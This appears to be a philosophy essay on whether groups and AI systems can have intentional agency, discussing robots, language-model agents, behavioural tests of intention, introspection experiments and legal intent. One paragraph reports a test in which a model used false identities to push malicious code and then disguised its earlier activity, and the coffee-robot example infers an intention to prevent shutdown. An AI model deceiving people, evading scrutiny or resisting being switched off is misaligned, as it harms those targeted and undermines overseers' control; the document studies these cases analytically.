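Groups are the best existing candidates for intentional agents without experience. Christian List and Philip Pettit argue that some groups have beliefs and intentions of their own. Suppose a company will launch a product only if demand is high and the factory is ready, and its three directors vote as follows:

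| | Is demand high? | Is the factory ready? | Should we launch? |
|---|---|---|---|
| First director | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Second director | Yes | No | No |
| Third director | No | Yes | No |
| Majority | Yes | Yes | No |

The majority views are inconsistent, though each director's own views are consistent. To act sensibly over time, the board needs a procedure for making its views consistent. It might vote only on the first two questions and accept what follows from the answers. It would then launch the product for reasons it has adopted as a board, although two of its three members think it shouldn't.

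If the standard theory is right about what intentions are, it is hard to see why a company's board can't have one, since the board's decision guides what the company does and the board will correct the plan if it goes wrong. Some philosophers, though, take talk of what a board believes to be shorthand for facts about its members. Few people think that a board is also phenomenally conscious, and List has argued that it isn't.

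If so, an intentional agent need not itself have experiences, a conclusion that the cases of sleepwalking and priming do not establish. But as Semler points out, a corporation's members are conscious. The directors read the reports, understand the question and care whether the launch succeeds. Someone who thinks that content or purpose must come from experience can say that the board's decisions get their content and purpose from the directors. Answering this objection would require an example of an intentional agent with no conscious parts.

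## Attributing intentional agency to artificial systems

A company's board may be an intentional agent that feels nothing, but its directors are conscious, and a critic can say that its purposes come from them. A machine might be a better example of an intentional agent without feelings, because it probably has no conscious parts. But it would first have to be an intentional agent, and machines differ greatly in what they can do with a goal.

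### Three machines

*Agency in Humans and AI* (Chai and Railton, 2025) describes a robot vacuum cleaner that learns a map of the room by wandering at random. It periodically sets out to check for dust, and switches itself on or off as the dust level changes. It guides its movements at least in the sense that it steers round a chair leg and carries on. Chai and Railton are willing to call it a modest kind of agent, along with a sponge larva that swims towards the light and finds a place to settle on a reef. A speck of dust blowing around the room is not an agent, even if it happens to follow the same path as the vacuum. Frankfurt's example of a spider that walks and a spider whose legs are moved by strings shows the same difference.

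The vacuum does less well on the other questions. It can stop when the floor is clean or the battery is low, but it has almost nothing else to weigh against cleaning. We ask its owner, not the vacuum, why it is cleaning under the sofa. A few of its routines can use the dust reading, but this is far less than the general availability for reasoning that Block had in mind.

The second machine has a slow planner and a fast motor system. In February 2025 the company Figure described Helix, a system that controls the upper body of a humanoid robot. According to Figure, a large network takes in camera images and a request in ordinary language, and seven to nine times a second it produces a list of numbers that summarizes what to do. A much smaller network receives this summary and the camera images, and sends commands to the arms, hands and torso 200 times a second. If somebody moves a cup, the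 small network can start to correct the reach without waiting for a new summary.

This design looks like Pacherie's division between an intention to act now and a motor intention. It may also share a weakness with the human system. If someone cancels the request mid-reach, the small network will presumably keep guiding the arm toward the old target until the next update arrives, much as the people in Pisella's experiment followed a dot after deciding not to. So the robot guides its movements and can stop them after a short delay, but a similar layout doesn't show that the list of numbers is an intention.

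The third machine, a language-model agent, has no body. It is a program in which a language model receives a task, writes commands for other software, reads the results and writes further commands. "Guiding a movement" can't mean steering a limb here, but the course that an agent steers and corrects could be a series of changes to the files on a computer rather than a path through space.

Gervais and Nay, in *The Phantom Agent*, tested whether an agent of this kind corrects its course. They told it to build a small web service with a login, then sabotaged the work with missing components, denied permissions, network port conflicts and corrupted settings. In fifty trials, with failures of varying severity in random order, the agent never switched to a different goal. It rarely just repeated a failed command, and sometimes it started again in another programming language. It finished more often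 when all four kinds of failure were present than when the problems were mild. Gervais and Nay think this is because small repairs were hopeless, so the agent had to find a completely new approach.

This meets Frankfurt's description of purposive behaviour, since whatever adjusted the agent's approach was separate from the sabotage. The agent also never drifted from its goal, but that is less impressive. The instruction was presumably in the text that the model processed at every step, so the agent couldn't lose track of its goal as the man who drove to his old address did.

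This kind of guidance also happens in steps. Someone reaching for a cup can change direction on the way, but the agent can't adjust a command once it has sent it. Similarly, a person throwing darts can't guide a dart in flight but can aim the next one differently. The agent guides the writing of each command and the sequence of commands.

### Lines and profiles

The philosopher Patrick Butlin has proposed one way to distinguish simple agency from acting for reasons in reinforcement learning systems, which learn by trial and error to get more of a numerical reward. He argues that such systems meet plausible conditions for a minimal form of agency. Some also use a model of their surroundings to work out where different actions would lead before choosing one, and Butlin thinks we can reasonably say that these systems act for reasons. They resemble the rats that pressed a lever less once they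 disliked the pellets it had brought. A system that only repeats previously rewarded actions is more like the overtrained rats, which kept pressing the lever.

Figure trained Helix differently, on about 500 hours of recordings of people operating the robot remotely, so it learned to do what the operators did in similar situations. The operators had reasons for reaching as they did, but it doesn't follow that the robot acts for those reasons when it reaches. Carruthers made the same point about the woman who grinds her coffee out of habit.

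Other researchers prefer a profile to a line. Chai and Railton list seven capacities, each of which comes in degrees:

- representing the surroundings, the system's own state and the behaviours open to it,
- having goals and directing resources towards them,
- assigning an expected value to each available behaviour,
- selecting and starting behaviour on that basis,
- planning sequences of actions and monitoring them,
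- learning from the difference between what it expected and what happened, and
- doing all this more or less without outside control.

According to *A three-dimensional typology of agency for advanced AI systems* (Fourie, 2026), Leonard Dung's profile of agency has five dimensions: goal-directedness, autonomy, efficacy, planning and intentionality. Chai and Railton's basic list, by contrast, doesn't mention intentionality separately.

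Profiles of a machine's capacities avoid fruitless arguments about whether a vacuum cleaner is an agent. They also show that a machine can be strong in one respect and weak in another. A language-model agent, for example, may plan well but learn little, because its network usually stays fixed while it works and it can use only the text in its input. But a profile doesn't determine how much of each capacity makes an action intentional.

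Wilson, Albarracin and colleagues (2026), in *Active Inference*, require intentionality, which they define as grounding one's actions in one's own beliefs and desires. Their model is an agent in a simple maze. Its beliefs are probabilities about where it is and what is there, and its desires are probabilities that favour some observations over others. Anyone can tell from these numbers why the agent turned left, but only because the researchers decided what each one stands for, which nobody did for the numbers in a language model.

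### If the outcome were guaranteed

Ward, MacDermott and colleagues (2024), in *The Reasons that Agents Act*, propose a definition that can be applied to behaviour alone. Roughly, an agent intends to cause an outcome with an action if some other action would be just as good for the agent, were it guaranteed to cause that outcome too. If the kitchen door were certain to swing open by itself, the woman could leave the knob alone and do just as well, so she turns it intending to open the door. If only the squeak of the hinge were guaranteed, she would still have to turn the knob, so she doesn't intend the squeak.

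In symbols, let *U*(*a*) be the value to the agent of the action *a*, and let *U*(*b* | *o*) be the value of an alternative *b* when *b* is guaranteed to bring about the outcome *o*. The agent intends *o* if, for some alternative,

*U*(*b* | *o*) ≥ *U*(*a*)

Ward and colleagues give the example of Bob, who burns down his garage to collect the insurance and destroys Alice's car as well. Suppose the payment is worth 10 to Bob, the garage is worth 2, and he doesn't care about the car.

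1. Burning the garage is worth 10 − 2 = 8 to him, and leaving it alone is worth 0.
2. If he were going to get the payment anyway, leaving the garage alone would be worth 10. Since 10 is more than 8, he intends to get the payment.
3. If Alice's car were going to burn anyway, leaving the garage alone would still be worth 0. Since 0 is less than 8, he doesn't intend to destroy the car, even if he knew that he would.

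Anscombe reached the same verdict about the man at the pump who knows about the poison but only wants his pay.

The full definition allows an agent to intend several outcomes together, because people often act for several reasons, none of which is enough alone. For example, Alice gives to charity to help people, to look good to her friends and to reduce her tax, but she would keep her money if she could have only one of these benefits. The set of intended outcomes must not include anything superfluous, such as receiving the charity's newsletter. The definition also takes account of circumstances. If a spy sends submarines a false signal that never arrives, and they happen to sail into the minefield anyway, he hasn't intentionally caused them to do so.

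The test identifies the means an agent intends as well as its ends. A robot tasked with fetching coffee would skip any necessary step that was going to happen anyway, so by this test it intends to get the beans, run the machine and prevent people from switching it off before it has finished.

A robot vacuum cleaner may have a different aim from the one its owner supposes. It would stay where it was if the floor were already clean, but it would also stay there if someone taped over its dirt sensor and left the floor dirty. Its behaviour is therefore directed at a low sensor reading, not at a clean floor. The frog that snaps at small dark things raised the same problem, and in the vacuum cleaner's case an experimenter can distinguish between the possible answers.

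Fourie describes a more serious case reported by the UK's AI Security Institute. During a cybersecurity test, Anthropic's model Mythos 5 researched the people who maintained a piece of software, created several false identities, and tried to get a maintainer to approve malicious code. When challenged, it altered its earlier activity to look harmless. Researchers could repeat such a test many times using a system that approves the code automatically. If the model then stopped creating false identities, that would be good evidence that it had created them to get approval and wasn't merely reproducing a familiar kind of story about hackers.

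Passing the test is not enough for intentional action. To apply it, we have to assume that the system chooses between actions and that some are better for it than others. On that assumption even a thermostat might pass, because it would leave the boiler off if the room were going to reach 20 degrees anyway. Ward and colleagues themselves distinguish the intention with which an agent acts from intentional action and from intentional mental states. An agent can also have the intention but fail the behavioural version of the test. This version agrees with the one based on the agent's own beliefs and values only if the agent adapts as well as possible to each change, which people often don't do. For example, a woman might, out of habit, turn the knob of a door that was about to open by itself.

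### Choice without mystery

Christian List, who argued together with Pettit that groups can have intentions, takes up the broader question of free will in *Can AI systems have free will?* (2025). He says that a system has free will if it is an intentional agent, it has alternative courses of action, and its intentional states make the difference to what it does. The system can be predictable, and its algorithms can be deterministic. None of these conditions refers to machine consciousness, which List mentions as a separate question.

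To decide whether something is an intentional agent, List asks whether we have good explanatory reasons to treat it as one. He takes this approach from Daniel Dennett, who counts something as an intentional system if we can usefully predict its behavior by attributing beliefs and goals to it. List notes that many people will think this makes agency depend too much on the observer, and he intends to reinterpret the approach. He doesn't claim that any present system meets his conditions.

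His last two conditions are close to what makes a movement voluntary. A language-model agent could write many different commands at any point, and which one it writes depends on its instructions and what it has read so far. If the states that carry this information count as beliefs and goals, the agent arguably meets all three conditions. Sceptics about machine agency mostly deny that these states are beliefs and goals.

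### Whose goals are they?

The most common objection is that a machine's goals come from outside. Rehak (2025), in *AI Narrative Breakdown. A Critical Assessment of Power and Promise*, argues that people set the "intentions" of AI systems, that developers introduce any randomness in their behaviour, and that the systems are therefore tools. Hugo Cossette-Lefebvre made a similar point at a symposium in May 2026, when he distinguished pursuing one's own ends from performing a task somebody else has assigned (reported in Facal, 2026, *Comparative Perspectives on Agency*).

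In its simple form, this objection would also rule out intentional actions by people who take their goals from others. A plumber who mends a stranger's tap has taken her goal from the customer, but she still mends the tap intentionally. The sceptic can reply that she accepted the job for her own reasons, such as needing the money, and could turn it down, whereas a machine has no such reasons for doing its task. This is a better argument, but people didn't choose their most basic wants either. At the same symposium, the philosopher Jeff Sebo warned against holding machines to a stricter standard than humans, whose goals also depend on biology and upbringing.

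Formosa, Hipólito and Montefiore (2025) argue in *Artificial Intelligence (AI) and the Relationship between Agency, Autonomy, and Moral Patiency* that current AI systems lack even basic agency, but that a bacterium has it. The bacterium didn't choose its goal, but the goal is its own survival, and it constantly adjusts itself to stay alive, whereas an AI system optimises something that its designers specified. They also say that such systems are rigid and can't adapt to new situations. That is hard to reconcile with an agent that changes programming language when its tools fail, but their point about survival doesn't depend on the claim about rigidity.

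Xabier Barandiaran develops the point into a definition, on which an agent must distinguish itself from its surroundings, have norms that arise from the conditions of its own existence, and actively regulate its exchanges with the world. Living things meet these conditions because they fall apart unless they keep rebuilding themselves. A robot vacuum that returns to its dock when its battery is low does something faintly similar, but it doesn't make or repair any of its parts. A language model does nothing to keep itself going. Barandiaran suggests that present systems may have intelligence without agency.

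His account explains why things matter in some sense to a bacterium but not to a thermostat. It is less clear that intentional action requires things to matter in this way. Someone who sacrifices her life to save a stranger acts intentionally against her own survival, and although she is alive, her metabolism doesn't explain what makes the act intentional. Barandiaran could answer that only a being with something at stake can have reasons at all. The dispute would then be much like the earlier one about whether a reason must be a reason *for* someone.

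Other sceptics deny that artificial systems have minds at all. According to Facal, the philosopher Anandi Hattiangadi holds that language models have no beliefs, desires or intentions, because they are statistical systems that reproduce patterns in what people have written. Calling something a statistical system doesn't rule out beliefs, any more than calling a brain a collection of cells does. Rehak makes the stronger claim that such systems contain no internal representations. This no longer fits the evidence, since researchers can find patterns inside them that stand for particular concepts, and can alter the systems' behaviour by changing those patterns.

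Hattiangadi is right that we can infer little from an artificial system's resemblance to people. If a stranger talks sensibly about her plans, we take this as evidence that she has plans, because it is hard to see what else would make her talk that way. But a language model has learned from an enormous amount of text by people who had plans. That could also explain why it talks as they do, so its talk is weaker evidence of plans than hers.

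Timaite and Castelle (2025), in *Agents Without Agency*, draw on sociology and anthropology to reject the other views' shared assumption that agency is a property of an individual. They argue that agency is a status that emerges from social interaction, is inseparable from accountability, and can change with the observer and the setting. They add that companies may benefit from persuading the public that their models are agents, since people may then blame the model instead of the company. This warning is useful even if their account of agency is wrong. As a general theory, the account fits responsibility better than guidance, since a spider crossing an empty cellar guides its own movements but is accountable to nobody.

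### Asking the machine

A language model, unlike a rat or a vacuum cleaner, can answer the question "Why?". In March 2025, researchers at Anthropic published an analysis of how one of the company's models, Claude 3.5 Haiku, adds 36 and 59. They found two parallel processes. One estimated the size of the total, and the other worked out from the final digits, 6 and 9, that the total must end in 5. Together these gave 95. But when asked how it had got the answer, the model described the method taught in school of adding the 6 and the 9, carrying the 1, and then adding the tens.

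The model had presumably learned to explain addition from people's explanations, but learned to add in some other way. Its explanation is no more reliable as a description of its method than a catcher's account of how he finds the ball. This mismatch doesn't show that the model wasn't adding, or that a model's reports about itself are always unrelated to what is happening inside it.

Lindsey (2026), in *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, tested this by changing the inside and seeing whether the reports changed too. As a model processes text, each layer of its network produces a long list of numbers, called its activations. Lindsey recorded the activations for a text in capital letters and subtracted those for a control text:

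*v* = *h*(capitals) − *h*(control)

The result, *v*, is a pattern that stands for something like "all capitals". He then added a multiple of it to the activations while the model was processing something else:

*h*′ = *h* + *αv*

where *α* sets the strength. He had already told the model that he might inject a "thought" in this way, and he asked whether it noticed one.

The two best models, Claude Opus 4 and 4.1, detected the injection and named the concept in about 20% of trials when Lindsey used the right layer and strength. In the example with capital letters, the model immediately reported an injected thought, which it described as related to loudness or shouting. It reported the thought before the injection had affected its written words in a way that could have revealed the concept. So it can't have worked out the answer by reading its own output, as a person might notice from her own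 remarks that she is in a bad mood.

Lindsey set four conditions for introspective awareness. The report must be accurate, and it must depend on the state that it describes. A model that calls itself a language model only because it learned to say so would fail the second condition. The state must also influence the report internally, rather than through the model's own output. Finally, the model must register the state *as* a state of its own before reporting it. If injecting the concept "love" merely makes the word "love" more likely, the model may finish the sentence "I am thinking about" with that word without recognising the state. It is harder for this effect alone to produce a correct answer when the model is asked whether it notices anything unusual. Lindsey regards his evidence for the fourth condition as indirect.

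Lindsey gives other reasons for caution. The models still failed most of the time, the injections were unlike anything a model normally encounters, and the mechanism might be narrow and shallow. The models also added details that nobody could check and that they may have made up, such as that a thought felt too intense. Lindsey doesn't claim that the models have experiences.

In 2026 Uzay Macar and colleagues found that some openly available models could also detect injections, with hardly any false alarms, and traced the ability to the training that follows a model's initial learning from text. But Harvey Lederman and Kyle Mahowald reported the same year that models can often detect that something is unusual without being able to identify it. When asked to identify it, their models tended to guess common, concrete words such as "apple". Similarly, the confidence of some students in Evans's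 reaching experiment changed with a drift in their hands that they couldn't correctly describe.

### A word it did not choose

Another of Lindsey's experiments bears more directly on the sense of agency. He placed an unsuitable word, "bread", in the model's reply, as if the model had written it. In its next turn, the model said the word was an accident. But if he also injected the pattern for "bread" into the activations that came before the word, the model said it had meant to write it. Opus 4 and 4.1 showed this effect most strongly. Lindsey concludes that the model uses its earlier activations to determine whether it was responsible for what it wrote.

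This is a kind of self-monitoring. It works a little like a comparator, in that the model checks its output against an earlier internal state, but it is more like Wegner's "I Spy" study, where people were more inclined to claim they had meant to stop at the swan if they had heard "swan" just beforehand. In both experiments, a well-timed idea led to a false claim of authorship. The model's claim was false even though it depended on something inside the model. And a model may only be checking whether a word fits what came before, which needn't involve any idea of itself as an author.

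Lindsey also tested whether models could control their internal states. He told them to write a sentence while either thinking or not thinking about an unrelated word, such as "aquariums". The models' internal representation of the word was stronger when they were told to think about it than when they were told not to, but in both cases it was stronger than if nobody had mentioned the word. So the models could adjust the strength of a representation on request but, like people trying not to think about something, couldn't suppress it entirely.

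### What would count as evidence

A person who turns left at a junction may have compared two routes or may have turned out of habit. *Before the Choice* (Sion, 2026) uses this kind of case to separate three easily confused claims, each of which needs its own evidence: that a system contains information about a possible future, that it actively works that future out, and that the information influences what it chooses.

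Sion's experiments show how hard it is to establish even the first claim. He described small mazes to a language model in words and asked it to choose between two paths. He then trained a probe, a simple program that reads the model's activations, to identify a place on the path the model had not chosen. He first planned to use the end of that path, but in all 300 trial mazes this was the place with the lowest reward listed in the instructions. A program could have found it without following either path, so he chose a place halfway along instead.

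The probe had to be right about both mazes in a related pair, and it succeeded in 2% of 293 pairs. Random guessing would succeed in about 3%, and a program that used only features of the text and the model's choice succeeded in 19.5%. Sion then found that even a success wouldn't have shown much, because a probe that can identify the chosen path may find the rejected one by elimination. In a follow-up designed to prevent this, the probe was right 52.1% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

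The model might still represent the path it rejects in a way that this probe missed. Sion also didn't test whether information about the future guides the choice, which is the claim that matters most for intention. To test that, researchers would have to alter the representation and see whether the choice changes, as Lindsey did with reports.

The four questions need different evidence, and for each of them observations of behaviour and of internal states can support one another:

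| Question | Behaviour | Internal states |
|---|---|---|
| Does it guide what it does? | It compensates for new kinds of interference | Information about an error changes the next step |
| Can it withhold or stop? | It stops when someone cancels the task, even halfway through | Altering its representation of the request changes whether it stops |
| Does it act intentionally? | It drops a means when the end is already secure | It represents the outcome before choosing, and altering that representation changes the choice |
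| What is it aware of? | Its reports reflect hidden changes that it can't infer from its own output | The report depends on the state that it describes |

The last row of the table concerns access. None of the tests in the table could show that a machine experiences anything, for the same reason that no test could show that the driver had an experience that left no trace.

A machine's fluent answer to "Why?" doesn't prove that it has an intention. One model that added 36 and 59 gave a clear, confident and false account of its method. An agent may also have intentions that it can't report. Rats can't tell us why they press a lever, but their behaviour can show that they do it for the pellets. When a machine gives an answer, we can treat it as a prediction and test it. If an agent says that it is deleting files to free up space, we can give it more space and see whether it stops. We can check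 a person's stated purpose in the same way.

### Moral status and legal responsibility

Even if a machine passed all these tests, it wouldn't follow that we could wrong it. Formosa and colleagues hold that a being must be conscious to matter morally for its own sake, although they allow that a future machine without consciousness might have a limited form of moral agency. On their view, such a machine could have duties towards us while we had none towards it. A newborn baby, by contrast, matters morally but can do very little intentionally.

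Not everyone accepts that consciousness is necessary for wellbeing. If a life goes well to the extent that one's desires are satisfied, a machine with real desires might be badly off when they are frustrated, even if it feels nothing. Simon Goldstein and Cameron Domenico Kirk-Giannini have used this idea to argue that some language-model agents could have wellbeing. Sebo thinks that intentional agency is more closely connected with moral status than minimal agency is. But getting from agency to moral status requires a theory of what makes a being matter, which evidence about agency can't supply.

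Legal distinctions give further reasons to keep these questions apart. Fourie distinguishes legal personhood, the capacity to have rights and duties, from legal agency, the ability to change them by acting. A baby has legal personhood but little legal agency. Gervais and Nay separate the question of a machine's legal status from the questions of when to attribute intent to its conduct and how to manage the risk it creates.

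They point out that courts have never needed to look into anyone's mind to attribute intent. In *Lucy v. Zehmer* (1954), a man who had signed an agreement to sell his farm said that he had been joking. The court held him to it, because what mattered was how his words and conduct reasonably appeared to the buyer. Courts also attribute intent to corporations. Gervais and Nay propose that courts consider five factors when deciding whether to treat an AI system's conduct as intentional:

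- how far it acts on its own initiative,
- whether it persists with a goal in spite of obstacles,
- whether its design leads people to rely on it,
- how hard it is to explain what it did, and
- how risky the setting is, or how vulnerable the people in it are.

Only the first two have much to do with agency as philosophers understand it. The others concern the people who use the system or who may need to prove a case against its makers. A court could therefore treat the same conduct as intentional in a claim for damages but not in a criminal trial, which Gervais and Nay regard as an advantage.

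Attributing intent to a machine in this way leaves responsibility with those who developed, deployed or used it, much as an employer may have to pay for what an employee does at work. Gervais and Nay oppose making AI systems legal persons, partly because this would let those people shift the blame. They also reject proposals to hold the systems criminally liable, since nobody can punish, deter or shame a program, and its developer or operator would end up paying any fine.
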